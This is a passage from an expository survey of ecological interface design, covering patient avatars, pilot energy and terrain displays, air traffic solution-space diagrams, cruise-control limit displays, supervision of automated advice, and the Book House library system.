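Several newer products show the patient as a picture without starting from a work domain model. *Design of a Novel Multifunction Decision Support Display for Anesthesia Care* (Tremper, Mace and colleagues, 2018) describes AlertWatch OR, which is modelled on an aircraft's flight display and shows organs as green, yellow or red icons. The Visual Patient Avatar, developed in Zurich and now sold by Philips, classifies each vital sign as too low, normal or too high. It then shows the results as an animated figure whose body pulses, whose lungs move and whose skin turns purple when oxygen is low.

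The avatar makes individual readings easy to recognise but does not show the balances behind them. In the bleeding patient with diluted blood, the avatar's skin colour would stay normal because the saturation was still 98%. The avatar's strength is that people can read it without looking straight at it. In *Avatar-Based Patient Monitoring With Peripheral Vision*, 30 anesthesia staff watched an animated cat while a patient monitor ran on a second screen, 45 degrees to the side. With the conventional monitor, they typically detected only the three changes out of 18 that altered the oximeter's tone. With the avatar, the median rose to 12 in one scenario and 8 in the other. The avatar was almost certain to do better because people cannot read numbers from the corner of the eye, but the test is still relevant because clinicians often have the monitor at the edge of their view.

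Tscholl, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *The Visual Patient Avatar for Intensive Care Monitoring*, review 22 publications on the avatar. In a study of 50 intensive care clinicians at five centres, the rate of correct answers was 25% higher with the avatar. In a trial using simulated emergencies, teams with only the avatar named the correct cause at 1.78 times the rate of teams with a conventional monitor, but the trial did not establish that they performed critical tasks as promptly. Teams with both displays side by side did at least about as well on those tasks as teams with the conventional monitor alone. Tscholl, who helped invent the avatar, and colleagues acknowledge the main gap in the evidence: "No study demonstrated improved patient outcomes."

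The pulse oximeter has more evidence from real operations. Watson and colleagues cite an Australian collection of more than 1,250 incidents in which the oximeter detected the problem first in 27% of cases, more than any other monitor. Those reports cannot show how much of this was due to the oximeter's tone and how much to the measurement itself, or how many patients would have been harmed without it.

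Researchers at hospitals in New York and Zurich are now collecting evidence on the avatar from routine surgery. *Effects of Philips Visual Patient Avatar on vital sign deviations*, a protocol from May 2026, describes a comparison of operations before and after each hospital introduced it. The main measure is the time vital signs spend outside set limits per hour of anesthesia, and the researchers will also count alarms. They had not begun the analysis when they published the protocol. Because the study has no randomised control group, it cannot separate the avatar's effect from other changes at the hospitals over the same period. It also does not measure complications or deaths.

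## Energy and terrain displays for pilots

An aircraft is easier to model than a patient because engineers know the equations of flight and aircraft already measure many of the quantities in them. Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have used this knowledge to design ecological displays for pilots and have run most of the experiments on those displays.

### Throttle, elevator and energy height

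A pilot controls height and speed mainly with the throttle and the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. Each control affects both height and speed. Raising the nose makes the aircraft climb but also slows it, and extra thrust can make it climb, speed up, or both.

The controls are easier to tell apart in terms of energy, which an aircraft stores as height and as speed. Dividing its total energy by its weight gives a length, the energy height:

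energy height = h + V²/2g

Here h is the height, V the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Energy height is how high the aircraft would get if it could exchange all its speed for height. At 1,000 m and 100 m/s, it is 1,000 + 510, or about 1,510 m. Suppose the pilot uses the elevator to dive to 700 m without adding thrust. If thrust and drag still cancel out, the dive only exchanges height for speed, and the energy height remains 1,510 m. Speed now accounts for 810 m of it, so the aircraft is flying at about 126 m/s. The pilot could pull up and return to 1,000 m at 100 m/s.

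The throttle changes the total. Let T be the thrust, D the drag, W the weight and γ the angle of climb in radians. For small angles,

(T − D)/W = γ + (dV/dt)/g

The left side is the rate at which the aircraft gains energy, which the pilot sets with the throttle. The right side is how the aircraft uses that energy, which the pilot sets with the elevator. If thrust exceeds drag by 5% of the aircraft's weight, the aircraft can climb at about 3 degrees at constant speed or accelerate at about 0.5 m/s² in level flight.

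*Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018), an overview of displays for people who steer vehicles, compares controlling an aircraft's height and speed to controlling DURESS, a simulated plant with two reservoirs. The throttle controls the supply of energy, the elevator divides it between the two reservoirs, height and speed, and drag drains some of it away.

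### A second path beside the tunnel

Amelink, Mulder and colleagues (2005), in *Theoretical Foundations for a Total Energy-Based Perspective Flight-Path Display*, described the pilot's task at several levels of abstraction. The goals are a speed and an altitude, the means are the physical controls, and energy connects the means to the goals. They added this energy information to a "tunnel in the sky", a display that draws the planned route as a series of frames receding into the distance. The pilot steers a marker, which shows where the aircraft is heading, through the frames. Without the energy information, the tunnel shows how high to fly but not how fast.

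The first addition is a horizontal line that shows the energy angle, (T − D)/W. This is the angle at which the aircraft would climb or descend if it kept its present thrust and a constant speed. The aircraft is speeding up when the line is above the marker and slowing down when it is below. The second addition is an energy track along the sides of the tunnel, drawn at the height where the aircraft would have the correct total energy at its present speed.

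Suppose an aircraft should be at 1,000 m and 100 m/s, but is 31 m too low and flying at 103 m/s. The extra speed is equivalent to 31 m of height, so the total energy is correct. A pilot reading separate dials might pull up to correct the height and reduce thrust to correct the speed, but reducing thrust would soon leave the aircraft with too little energy. On the energy display, the aircraft is level with the energy track but below the centre of the tunnel, so the pilot should raise the nose and leave the throttle unchanged. If the aircraft were at 1,000 m and 103 m/s, it would be in the centre of the tunnel but 31 m above the energy track, and the pilot should reduce thrust.

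*Investigation of Energy Management during Approach* (van den Hoven, de Jong and colleagues, 2010) reports a test with seven professional pilots, who averaged 7,100 flying hours. Approach is the hardest phase for managing energy, because the aircraft has to lose both height and speed. Each pilot flew 12 simulated approaches, half with the energy display and half with an ordinary tunnel display with target-speed markers.

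Pilots kept closer to the correct total energy with the energy display (p = 0.002) but reported a higher workload (p = 0.039). The researchers had expected workload to fall. On the four approaches modelled on real ones, the gain in accuracy was clear only in continuous descents, which require gentler changes of speed than the usual stepped approach. Four pilots preferred the ordinary tunnel, two the energy display, and one had no preference.

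Part of the trouble was that the energy track looked like something to fly along, even though the display represented the physics correctly. Pilots sometimes steered the heading marker towards the track when they should have kept the marker in the tunnel and adjusted the throttle. After seeing this in an early trial with two pilots, van den Hoven and colleagues drew the track and the energy line in the same colour to show that they belonged together, but the confusion persisted. The pilots had only about two hours of briefing and practice, and more might have helped.

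The energy display also doesn't show how fast the aircraft can lose energy. Suppose a pilot descends at 3 degrees while slowing by half a metre per second every second. This requires an energy angle of about 6 degrees below the horizon. If the aircraft can reach only 4.5 degrees with its engines idling, the pilot can't follow the route without lowering the flaps or wheels to add drag. When van den Hoven and colleagues modelled a small jet on approaches to Amsterdam, it couldn't lose energy fast enough on the final descent with its flaps and wheels up. Van Geel, Borst and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Design and Evaluation of Vertical Situation Display Reflecting Aircraft Configuration Changes* with a side-view display that reflects how lowering the flaps or wheels changes the aircraft's energy limits.

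### Can the aircraft climb over the mountain?

Many modern cockpits have synthetic vision, a computer-drawn view of the terrain ahead that remains clear in cloud or darkness. Pilots judge distance and height poorly from this view. A peak 600 m above the aircraft and 6 km away looks the same as one 1,200 m above it and 12 km away.

Both peaks are about 5.7 degrees above the horizon, though, so the aircraft has to climb at that angle or more to fly over either one. *Ecological Synthetic Vision Display to Support Pilot Terrain Awareness* (Borst, Mulder and van Paassen, 2009) uses this by adding overlays that relate the terrain to what the aircraft can do. The version analysed in *Visualizing Rules, Regulations, and Procedures in Ecological Information Systems* (Comans, 2017) has a pair of bars at the steepest climb the aircraft can sustain at full power. The aircraft can clear a peak if the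 bars are above it, but the pilot has to turn if they are below it. A second pair shows the steepest climb at the current throttle setting.

The display also shows how long the pilot can wait before climbing. If the aircraft can climb at 7 degrees, it needs about 4.9 km to gain 600 m, so with the nearer peak 6 km away it can fly level for another 1.1 km, or 11 seconds at 100 m/s. A box around the heading marker grows as this distance runs out. When the box reaches a set of brackets, it is too late to climb over the peak.

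The researchers compared their display with one that commanded an escape manoeuvre. Pilots with the ecological display were more aware of the situation and made better decisions in unanticipated events. According to Comans, these events were system failures while pilots were finding their way through mountains. The bars dropped when the aircraft lost climbing ability, and pilots with the ecological display immediately began looking for another way out. Pilots with the command display did not always notice the loss and tended to follow commands that no longer suited the aircraft.

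In normal runs, pilots understood the situation better with the ecological display but responded more slowly and flew closer to the terrain. The smaller clearance is more worrying than the slower response, which may not matter much because the display is meant to show trouble developing well before a last-minute alarm would sound.

The same approach can help a pilot whose engines have all failed. The aircraft's only remaining energy is then in its height and speed. From a height of 1,000 m, an aircraft that glides 12 m for every metre it descends can reach ground up to 12 km away. *An Ecological Approach to Support Pilot Terrain Awareness* (Sjer, Borst and colleagues, 2007) presents a display that helps pilots find a landing place after such a failure. In a simulator, pilots understood the terrain much better with this display than with existing terrain-avoidance systems. The comparison somewhat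 favoured the new display, because the existing systems warn of collisions and do not help pilots choose where to land.

### Flying close to a visible limit

Rasmussen warned in 1997 that people's work tends to drift towards the boundary of safe performance. If a display makes that boundary easy to see, operators may go right up to it. An aircraft that passes 50 feet above a ridge still clears it, but the pilot has no room for a downdraught, a weak engine or an uncharted mast.

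Pilots in the terrain experiment did fly closer to the terrain, partly because they were compared with pilots following a command to climb hard, who may gain a large margin without choosing one. But Comans reports that showing climb performance reduced collisions with terrain to zero.

Another experiment, which used a side-view display of terrain and traffic, had a similar result. No pilot came within 1,000 feet of the ground with the conventional version, but several did with the ecological one. The ecological version had a line showing the climb needed to keep a safe distance, but the line was thin and hard to relate to the terrain.

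Comans replies, citing *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, that this behaviour comes from what designers left out of the model and is not an inherent fault of the method. They had modelled the physical limits but not the rules that keep pilots away from those limits, such as the minimum safe altitude. Designers can add these rules to the work domain model and draw them as constraints too.

To test this, Comans added an amber layer 1,000 feet thick above the terrain on the synthetic vision display. Sixteen pilots, nine commercial and seven recently graduated, each flew 16 simulated climbs out of a fjord, half with the layer and half without. Both versions had the climb bars. Pilots cleared the terrain by more when they could see the layer (F(1, 14) = 5.44, p < 0.05). In the easier scenarios with the layer, they came within 900 feet of the ground in only one run in 32. The improvement was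 smaller in the harder scenarios, where pilots had to climb at full power immediately to stay above the layer.

Pilots still used the limit as a target. In 29% of the easier runs, they switched to adjusting power and pitch to keep the heading marker just above the amber layer. Drawing the margin therefore moved the boundary they flew to, but did not stop them from flying close to one. This is acceptable if the margin is large enough, but it makes the choice of margin more important.

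Comans argues that displays should show the terrain's true outline as well as the margin, although showing only the margin might seem safer. Comans cites a China Airlines Boeing 747 that went into a steep dive in 1985. The crew could recover only by pulling harder than the aircraft's structural limits allowed, which damaged it but left it able to fly. In an emergency, pilots need to know which limits are rules they can break and how much room lies beyond them.

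A second experiment gave less support for drawing safety margins. Eight experienced pilots and eight students used a side-view display to deal with terrain and other aircraft, and half of them saw the safety margins drawn separately from the physical limits. That half did not stay further from the terrain than the others, although their flight paths varied less. Comans blames short training and unsuitable scenarios, which is plausible, but the evidence for drawing margins still comes mainly from one successful experiment.

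### Keeping clear of other aircraft

The constraint is harder to draw when the obstacle moves. *Ecological Interface Design of a Tactical Airborne Separation Assistance Tool* (Van Dam, Mulder and van Paassen, 2008) describes a display designed for a future in which pilots choose their own routes and keep clear of other traffic themselves. Each aircraft has a protected zone that others should not enter, typically a disc with a radius of up to 5 nautical miles (9.3 km).

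Whether two aircraft will come too close depends on their relative velocity, which few pilots are used to thinking about. Suppose another aircraft is 50 km ahead and flying straight towards the pilot at the same speed. The edge of its protected zone is about 11 degrees to the side, but the pilot has to turn by more than 21 degrees to avoid the zone. This is because both aircraft are moving, so the direction of the relative velocity changes by only half the angle of the turn.

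The designers drew a wedge containing all the relative velocities that lead into the protected zone, then shifted it by the other aircraft's velocity so that pilots could compare it directly with their own speed and heading. A pilot whose velocity arrow ends inside the wedge is in conflict and can resolve the conflict by moving the arrow's tip outside the wedge. The same display shows a wedge for each of the other aircraft, along with the pilot's own minimum and maximum speeds.

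The early version assumed that an aircraft could turn instantly, so a pilot who chose a heading just outside the wedge could end up inside it after completing the turn. Later versions allow for the time a normal turn takes.

Van Paassen and colleagues report that pilots used the display to understand the conflict and seldom just steered for the nearest clear space. The pilots said they preferred this display to one that only issued commands. The group later adapted the design for air traffic controllers.

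### How flying differs from running a plant

Pilots also have less reason than plant operators to find the cause of a fault. According to van Paassen and colleagues, after a mechanical failure a crew usually reconfigures the aircraft, watches its resources and finds somewhere to land, leaving the repair to mechanics. A pilot in an unanticipated event therefore mainly needs to know what the aircraft can still do. The terrain display met that need by showing that the aircraft could no longer climb as steeply, though not why.

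Delays are also more dangerous for pilots than for DURESS operators, who only reach their targets later if they act slowly. A pilot who turns slowly may lose separation from another aircraft. Pilots also work on several time scales at once. They keep the aircraft steady over seconds, follow a path over minutes, and manage the route and fuel over hours. A display for avoiding terrain has to account for the few seconds it takes to pull up into a climb, but those seconds don't matter in a display for planning the whole flight. Most ecological displays for vehicles have covered only one time scale, and van Paassen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet designed one that integrated several.

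Pilots can often see the world outside, whereas plant operators can't see inside their pipes. A pilot's display therefore has to match the view through the window, or the pilot will struggle to combine the two. This is one reason the energy display looks so different from the DURESS funnels, even though the balances behind them are similar. The energy track lies in the same scene as the route, while the funnels occupy their own part of the screen.

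Van Paassen and colleagues recommend adding to existing displays before trying to replace them, partly because aircraft instruments already fill the panel and authorities certify both the equipment and the pilots' training. They also depart from the EID principle that operators should act directly on the display where possible, because a pilot in turbulence needs a solid stick and throttle.

Additions to a familiar screen still compete with the rest of it for pilots' attention. In the test by van den Hoven and colleagues, both displays listed the speeds at which to lower the flaps and wheels, but pilots using the energy display often missed this information because they were watching the energy track.

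## Displays for supervising automated controllers

A pilot who flies by hand with an energy or terrain display mainly has to understand the aircraft and its surroundings. When a program flies the aircraft, or advises an air traffic controller on how to keep two aircraft apart, someone also has to supervise the program. It may be using bad data or have reached a built-in limit even when nothing is wrong with the aircraft.

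### Where the automation belongs in the model

The same problem arises in flexible manufacturing, where several machine tools can each make many kinds of parts and a program decides which tool makes each part. Suppose the program has assigned a milling machine 20 parts that take an hour each, but the machine has only 16 hours available before a deadline.

An analyst can leave the program out of the work domain model, as Vicente's definition of a work domain suggests. The model then covers only the orders, the machines and their available hours. A display based on it would show 20 hours of work against 16 hours of capacity, so the supervisor could see that the plan is impossible, whether a program or a colleague made it. But the display wouldn't show why the program made the mistake or whether its other plans are sound. Operators in the Leningrad trial hesitated to take over from the automatic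 controller for a similar reason.

Another option is to include the program in the model as another piece of equipment, with lasting properties such as the number of jobs it can schedule. Designers can then display its limits alongside those of the machines. However, the hierarchy then mixes the means of making parts with the means of choosing how to make them, which could make it harder to follow.

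The analyst can also give the program its own hierarchy. The program's purpose, at the top, might be to minimise late orders. Lower levels would contain the rule it uses to rank jobs and the data it reads, including a table of machine hours. A supervisor who followed the links down might find that the table still listed 20 hours for the milling machine because nobody had entered a four-hour maintenance stop.

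In *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis*, Mazaeva and Bisantz (2007) drew separate abstraction hierarchies for a camera and its automated components, then compared these with a decision ladder, which traces the steps of a task. The hierarchies showed which components the automation uses and how they serve the camera's purposes, while the ladder showed how the automatic steps and the user's steps fit together.

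A designer might want both a decision ladder and an abstraction hierarchy of an automatic camera. Automatic exposure systems commonly assume a scene of average brightness, so they make snow look grey. The ladder would show when the camera sets the exposure, while the hierarchy could include the brightness assumption, which photographers need to know to decide when to override the setting. Mazaeva and Bisantz found that the two models contain different information, but they did not test whether people use a camera better with a display based on either.

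Amelink (2010), in *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, also separated the automation from the work domain, but proposed that person and machine use the same representation of the domain's constraints. A supervisor could then see the machine's choice as a point or path on a familiar display of those constraints. But an error in the shared representation would affect both the supervisor's judgment and the machine's choices.

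Amelink extended the hierarchy for unmanned aircraft with an axis for how much control the automation handles. Once the automation can keep the aircraft stable and follow a path, the operator can concentrate on the mission and needs less information about stability. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that automation does not always take over in this order. For example, a car's navigation device chooses the turns, but the driver still steers and picks the destination. They prefer to organise the model by time span.

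### How another aircraft becomes a forbidden region

The solution space diagram gives air traffic controllers a version of the Delft group's display for pilots, which marks conflicts with other aircraft as wedges. When a controller selects an aircraft on the radar screen, a ring appears around it. Direction from the centre represents heading, and distance represents speed. The inner and outer edges mark the aircraft's minimum and maximum speeds, so every point in the ring is a combination of speed and heading the aircraft can fly. Some of these combinations are unsafe because they would conflict with other aircraft.

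Suppose aircraft B is 18 nautical miles east and 24 north of aircraft A, at the same altitude. It is therefore 30 miles away, 37 degrees to the right of north. B is flying west at 300 knots. A program advises that A fly north at 400 knots. The controller can check this advice against a region calculated as follows:

- Find the directions that lead to B. Seen from 30 miles away, B's protected zone, with its radius of 5 miles, extends 9.6 degrees to each side of B, since sin 9.6° = 5/30. A will enter the zone if its velocity relative to B points between 27 and 46 degrees to the right of north.
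- Convert these into velocities that A can fly. As on the pilots' display, the computer shifts the wedge by B's velocity, which moves its tip from the centre of the diagram to the point for 300 knots west.
- Compare the advice with the shifted wedge. Relative to B, an aircraft flying north at 400 knots moves 300 knots east and 400 knots north, which is 37 degrees to the right of north and straight at B. The advised velocity therefore lies in the middle of the wedge, and the aircraft would collide in 3.6 minutes.

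In general, if d is the distance between the aircraft in nautical miles, A is in conflict when the angle between its relative velocity and the line to B is less than

arcsin(5/d)

The controller can also use the diagram to find a better instruction. If A flies north, every speed from 285 to about 580 knots is unsafe, so changing speed alone won't help if A can only fly between 350 and 430 knots. At 400 knots, however, A can avoid the zone by turning about 15 degrees right to pass behind B, or about 15 degrees left to pass in front. The choice may depend on A's destination, other traffic or how much margin the controller wants.

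### Advice based on a false position

Radar doesn't supply all the data the computer needs to draw this diagram, so a future system would probably add data that aircraft broadcast, such as their position, velocity and next waypoint. Field studies have found errors of up to 7.5 nautical miles in the broadcast positions. Many of these errors result from delayed or missing messages, which make an aircraft appear further back along its path than it is.

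Suppose B's broadcast puts it 7.5 miles behind its true position. According to this data, A would pass 6 miles in front of B by flying north at 400 knots, so the advised velocity now lies just outside the wedge. The advice and the diagram both use the false position, so they agree even though the aircraft are still on a collision course.

The radar screen, however, shows B in its true position. The wedge should open toward B, but it points about 10 degrees too far to the right. A controller who notices the mismatch can work out that the data behind the advice is wrong. If B were 100 miles away in the same direction, the mismatch would be only about 3 degrees. The error is also harder to spot when wedges from many aircraft overlap.

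Bijsterbosch, Borst and colleagues (2015), in *Ecological Interface Design: Sensor Failures in Air Traffic Control Decision-Making*, tested whether explicit links between aircraft and wedges would help. The links connected two levels of the abstraction hierarchy, objects and the constraints they create. The 16 participants were students and staff at Delft who already knew the diagram but had no professional experience as controllers. For eight of them, clicking on a wedge highlighted the aircraft that caused it, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its wedge. The other eight had to match wedges to aircraft by shape and direction.

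Participants supervised about 11 aircraft at a time, in either orderly streams or more complex traffic. The program gave four pieces of advice in each run and carried each one out unless the participant rejected it within 30 seconds. In the runs with a fault, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 miles behind its true one, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong.

The researchers asked participants to think aloud, and at first counted a success whenever someone identified the faulty aircraft. By this measure, the group with highlighting did better in both orderly (p = 0.027) and complex traffic (p = 0.022). In a later analysis, they counted a success only if the participant also explained that the reported position lagged behind the true one. The difference was then significant only in complex traffic (p = 0.046). Participants' comments suggested that both groups could tell something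 was wrong, but that those without highlighting had more trouble finding the faulty aircraft.

Better diagnosis did not clearly lead to better decisions. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected wrong advice. Both often accepted it, and one person in each group never rejected any. This was partly because participants could control an aircraft by hand only after the program had given advice about it. Ten of the 16 used the accept and reject buttons mainly to gain control and then carried out their own solution, so accepting advice did not necessarily mean trusting it.

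The researchers expected highlighting to save time, but in orderly traffic with a fault, people with highlighting took longer to respond and inspected more aircraft. The most efficient method was to click on the wedges nearest the advised velocity to see which aircraft to check. Three people discovered this, and two of them rejected most of the wrong advice. Training everyone to use this method might have produced a larger benefit, though two people are too few to show that.

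The evidence for highlighting is fairly weak. Each group had only eight people, and the stricter result barely reached significance in an experiment with many measures. Participants had also seen two faults in training and knew that more could occur, whereas a controller on the job may not be looking for them. Since everyone had the diagram, the experiment didn't test whether the diagram itself helps people catch bad advice.

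An ecological display that shows every safe speed and heading may often lead supervisors to prefer a different solution from the program's, even when the program is right. In the study, some participants kept adjusting aircraft to improve on solutions that already worked. Such independent judgement is valuable when the program's advice is wrong, but it takes time and attention even when the advice is good.

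### Cruise control with visible limits

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed, or at a set distance in time behind a slower car. It can brake only up to a limit, after which the driver has to take over. If the car ahead slows and then holds a steady speed, the deceleration needed to avoid hitting it is at least

(closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the required deceleration is 1.7 m/s², or 0.17 g. At 15 metres per second, it is 0.38 g. A system limited to 0.28 g can handle the first case but not the second, although the gap is the same. Drivers therefore can't judge from distance alone whether the system can brake hard enough.

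Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, used a single yellow shape on a small dashboard screen to show the driver's relation to the car ahead. The shape moves down the screen as the gap in seconds shrinks, grows taller as the time to collision falls, and widens as the closing speed rises. It is a triangle, like a yield sign, when the driver is closing in on the car ahead or matching its speed, and a trapezoid when the car ahead is pulling away. Dashed lines mark the limits of the system's braking, and the driver has to act when the shape extends past them.

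Twenty-four drivers, half of them with the display, each made four 20-minute drives in a simulator, two by hand and two with cruise control available. In heavy traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked too hard for the cruise control to keep its set distance. Drivers without the display had five collisions in these conditions, while those with it had none. Seppelt and Lee give p = 0.025 for this difference, which is somewhat optimistic. If each collision were equally likely in either group, all five would fall in the same group about 6% of the time. One driver may also have had several of the five collisions.

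The braking results are stronger. When drivers braked in response to these failures, those with the display had more distance to spare (p < 0.001). Their reaction times also stayed fairly constant as the failures became more severe, while drivers without the display took longer to react. The display did not seem to overload drivers. In rain, those who had it answered spoken questions about restaurants in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for the others, and were no less accurate.

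The display did not help drivers handle cruise control failures in rain, when the radar sometimes stopped detecting the car ahead and the system sped up. The shape faded from yellow to grey as the rain got heavier, and froze whenever the sensor failed. Drivers mostly avoided using cruise control in the rain, so there were only 46 braking responses to compare. Seppelt and Lee also suspect that the fading made it harder to notice when the shape had frozen.

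The study had two other limitations. A driver who left cruise control on could encounter 44 failures in a 20-minute drive, far more than on a real road. The comparison group had no display, so a simple warning might have worked just as well.

In *Keeping the driver in the loop*, Seppelt and Lee (2019) compared continuous feedback about how close the system was to its limits with separate warnings, in two experiments with 48 drivers in all. Drivers who continuously saw or heard this feedback relied on the system more appropriately, understood it better, and more often acted before a failure became serious. Combining pictures and sound worked better than using either alone.

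Warnings can still work well in an emergency. A report from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, tested four ways to warn drivers that cruise control had reached its braking limit. In severe braking, drivers reacted more slowly than those without cruise control only when the warning combined a visual signal, a sound, a vibrating seat and a pulse of the brakes. Drivers came about equally close to a collision with all four warnings. A continuous display may therefore be most useful before the emergency, when a driver is deciding whether to leave the system on.

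Zhang and Lintern (2024) argue that companies have put automated driving systems on public roads with little evidence that they improve safety or productivity, and that development has been piecemeal. They used work domain analysis to build a more comprehensive model, which could help designers identify constraints that a display for a single function, such as cruise control, would leave out.

### Should a display show constraints, confidence or reasons?

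A designer could show the program's confidence in its advice, or an explanation of that advice, instead of the constraints. In the air traffic example, neither would necessarily expose the false position. A program that relied on the broadcast could report high confidence, and its explanation that A would pass 6 miles in front of B would follow correctly from the data. The wedge would look normal too. The controller can find the error only because radar provides another position for B on the same screen. A display of constraints therefore has an advantage when it includes evidence that the program did not use.

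Displaying the program's confidence is more useful when the program can detect a reason for doubt, such as a weak sensor signal, and the person has no time to investigate. Seppelt and Lee's first display conveyed this kind of confidence by using fading colour to show how reliable the sensor data was. The fading didn't help, but the display of braking limits did. This comparison isn't fair, however, because drivers seldom used cruise control in the rain and the fading may have hidden other information.

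Some evidence also supports giving reasons. Seppelt and Lee cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people relied on an automated aid more appropriately after learning why it might fail. People can learn about such general weaknesses in training, but a live display can show whether one of them matters now.

Most direct comparisons in aviation have tested displays that show constraints against displays that only give advice. In the Delft terrain experiment, for example, the commands came without a confidence rating or an explanation, so the ecological display's advantage over them doesn't show that constraints work better than confidence ratings or explanations.

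A European project called MAHALO came closer to testing this with machine learning. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, the project trained a system to resolve conflicts between aircraft, partly on data about controllers' performance and strategies. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* reports trials with 35 working controllers in two countries. The researchers varied whether the system's advice appeared as a plain arrow, a diagram, or a diagram with text, and whether it followed the individual controller's style, the group's average style, or an optimised solution.

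This design can separate the effect of the diagram from the effect of adding explanatory text to it. But no controller received the text without the diagram, so the design can't show whether the text alone would have worked as well.

Varying the style of the advice matters because controllers may accept a solution only when it matches what they would have chosen themselves. A high acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of whether they rely on advice appropriately. If nine out of ten pieces of advice are sound, a controller who accepts all ten has a higher acceptance rate than one who accepts only the nine sound ones. To compare displays of constraints, confidence and reasons fairly, researchers would have to include some wrong advice and count how often controllers accept sound advice and reject wrong advice.

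## Work governed by intentions: libraries, command posts and organisations

An air traffic controller can check a program's advice because aircraft obey the laws of motion, but no such law determines which novel a reader will enjoy or where an enemy will attack. Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990), in *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*, distinguish work domains by what makes their behaviour regular. In a causal domain, such as a power station, the regularity comes from the laws of nature, so an engineer can predict what the plant will do from how its parts fit together. In an intentional domain, such as a company, it comes from people's goals, rules and values.

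Nobody can predict the decisions of a company's staff from physical laws, so it is more practical to ask what the staff want, what situation they face and what limits they work under. Rasmussen and colleagues think this explains why the senior managers Mintzberg studied preferred conversation, and even gossip, to statistical reports, since hearsay may be the best guide to how other people's values are changing.

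*The Ecological Approach to Interface Design in Intentional Domains* (Wong, 1997) describes a range of domains, with process plants at one end and libraries and websites, whose users decide what to do and when, at the other. Many domains fall in between. Ambulance dispatch and military command are in the middle because staff use their own judgement but work within rules and with shared equipment.

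People also reason differently when they know the purpose of a rule. Rasmussen and colleagues cite experiments by Wason and Johnson-Laird in which people chose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Typically about 13% chose correctly when the rule linked vowels to odd numbers, compared with about 70% when a logically equivalent rule required a supervisor to sign the back of any bill over $50. Familiarity with bills may have helped, but the result gives designers some reason to display purposes as well as rules.

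### What replaces mass and energy?

The second level of a plant's abstraction hierarchy contains balances of mass and energy. Rasmussen and colleagues keep this level for organisations, where people need it to compare very different activities. They can use money and staff numbers because, like mass, these don't normally appear or vanish. But only "human conventions" conserve them: "you do not kill people or burn money".

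Some of the arithmetic therefore carries over. Suppose a hospital department starts the month with €200,000, receives €50,000 and records €70,000 of spending. It should have €180,000 left. If the account holds €165,000, then €15,000 is unaccounted for, like water lost from a leaking tank.

Priorities have no such balance. Rasmussen and colleagues also put the speed of a treatment and its side effects at the hospital's second level, but no equation determines how much harm a faster cure is worth. The table compares second levels from their models, Wong's, and a display for army commanders, tested in *Raptor* (Hall, 2009).

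| Work domain | Purpose | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| DURESS | Supply water at the right temperatures | Balances of mass and energy |
| Manufacturing company | Carry out financial, market and social policies | Flows of money, materials, equipment and staff |
| Hospital | Cure and care for patients, and do research, within budgets and the law | Chance of cure, speed against side effects, flow of patients, distribution of funds |
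| Ambulance dispatch | Send ambulances to emergencies | Dispatch within three minutes, with little disruption to other work |
| Army battalion | Accomplish the mission | Use of limited people, equipment and supplies to reach objectives |

The company model shows how an analyst can describe a whole organisation. One level describes the flow of money from sales and bonds to purchasing, salaries and investment. The levels below it contain functions such as manufacturing and personnel administration, then the processes that carry them out, and finally the buildings, machines and staff. A manager who wants to cut salaries could follow the links up to the union agreements that limit the cut, and down to the list of vacancies.

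Analysts can't derive such a model from engineering drawings, so Rasmussen and colleagues advise them to interview people at every level of the organisation and ask why they do each activity and how else they could do it. The answers may be incomplete, and an analyst may mistake a habit for a purpose, because in stable conditions staff follow rules of practice that evolved to serve the organisation's goals and no longer think about the goals themselves.

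### The Book House

Researchers at Risø applied these ideas to finding novels in a public library. Pejtersen (1989) started from 134 conversations between readers and librarians, recorded in Danish libraries in 1976. The two most common strategies made little use of what the reader wanted from a book. In 125 searches, people looked for a known author or title. In 65, the librarian judged the reader by cues such as age and sex, then suggested the usual authors. When a woman of about fifty asked for love stories, the librarian suggested Morten Korch, and she replied that she knew him "by heart".

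Librarians rarely used the analytical strategy, which meant asking about the reader's needs and searching for books that met them. This strategy required librarians to remember the contents of thousands of books. Some readers named a book they had liked and asked for something similar, and others browsed.

To support these strategies, Pejtersen described books and readers' needs in the same terms:

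- Subject matter: what happens in the book.
- Frame: its time, place and social setting.
- Author's intention: the emotions or ideas the book is meant to convey.
- Accessibility: how hard the book is to read, including the size of the type.

The record for Bent Haller's *The Song of Sperm Whales*, for example, describes a calf's struggle to survive in the sea of the 1980s. It lists the book's message as criticism of pollution, describes the book as exciting and sad, and gives a recommended reading age of eleven and up.

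Some of these categories are related as means and ends, although they don't form a strict abstraction hierarchy. Pejtersen points out that a reader who asks for science fiction may want future technology, excitement, social criticism or just an easy read. If the reader wants excitement, a ghost story may do as well, but a librarian who knows only the requested genre can't make that substitution.

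Four librarians classified 3,500 novels, half the fiction stock of a library in Hjortespring, near Copenhagen. Each book took about an hour, so the whole job was roughly two years of full-time work for one person. Readers could then search by category, look for books similar to one they knew, browse pictures or browse book descriptions. Each picture stood for a group of related subjects, so choosing the prison picture also retrieved books about punishment and criminals. *The book house*, a report on the visual design, explains that the icons were part of a spatial metaphor meant for novices.

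Readers could select only keywords that applied to at least one book, so a misspelt or unknown term never led to an empty result. This is the library equivalent of showing operators which actions are possible. The four options did not include judging readers by age and sex. Pejtersen had considered how a computer might do this, but noted that it raised privacy questions.

The library's ordinary users, aged seven to over fifty, tried the system for six months in 1988. Pejtersen reports that category searches made up 31% of 6,000 logged searches, more than any other kind. Readers now often used the analytical strategy that librarians had found too demanding. When a search failed, they usually switched strategy instead of reading the help text. They also began to borrow books they had passed over on the shelves because the covers looked boring.

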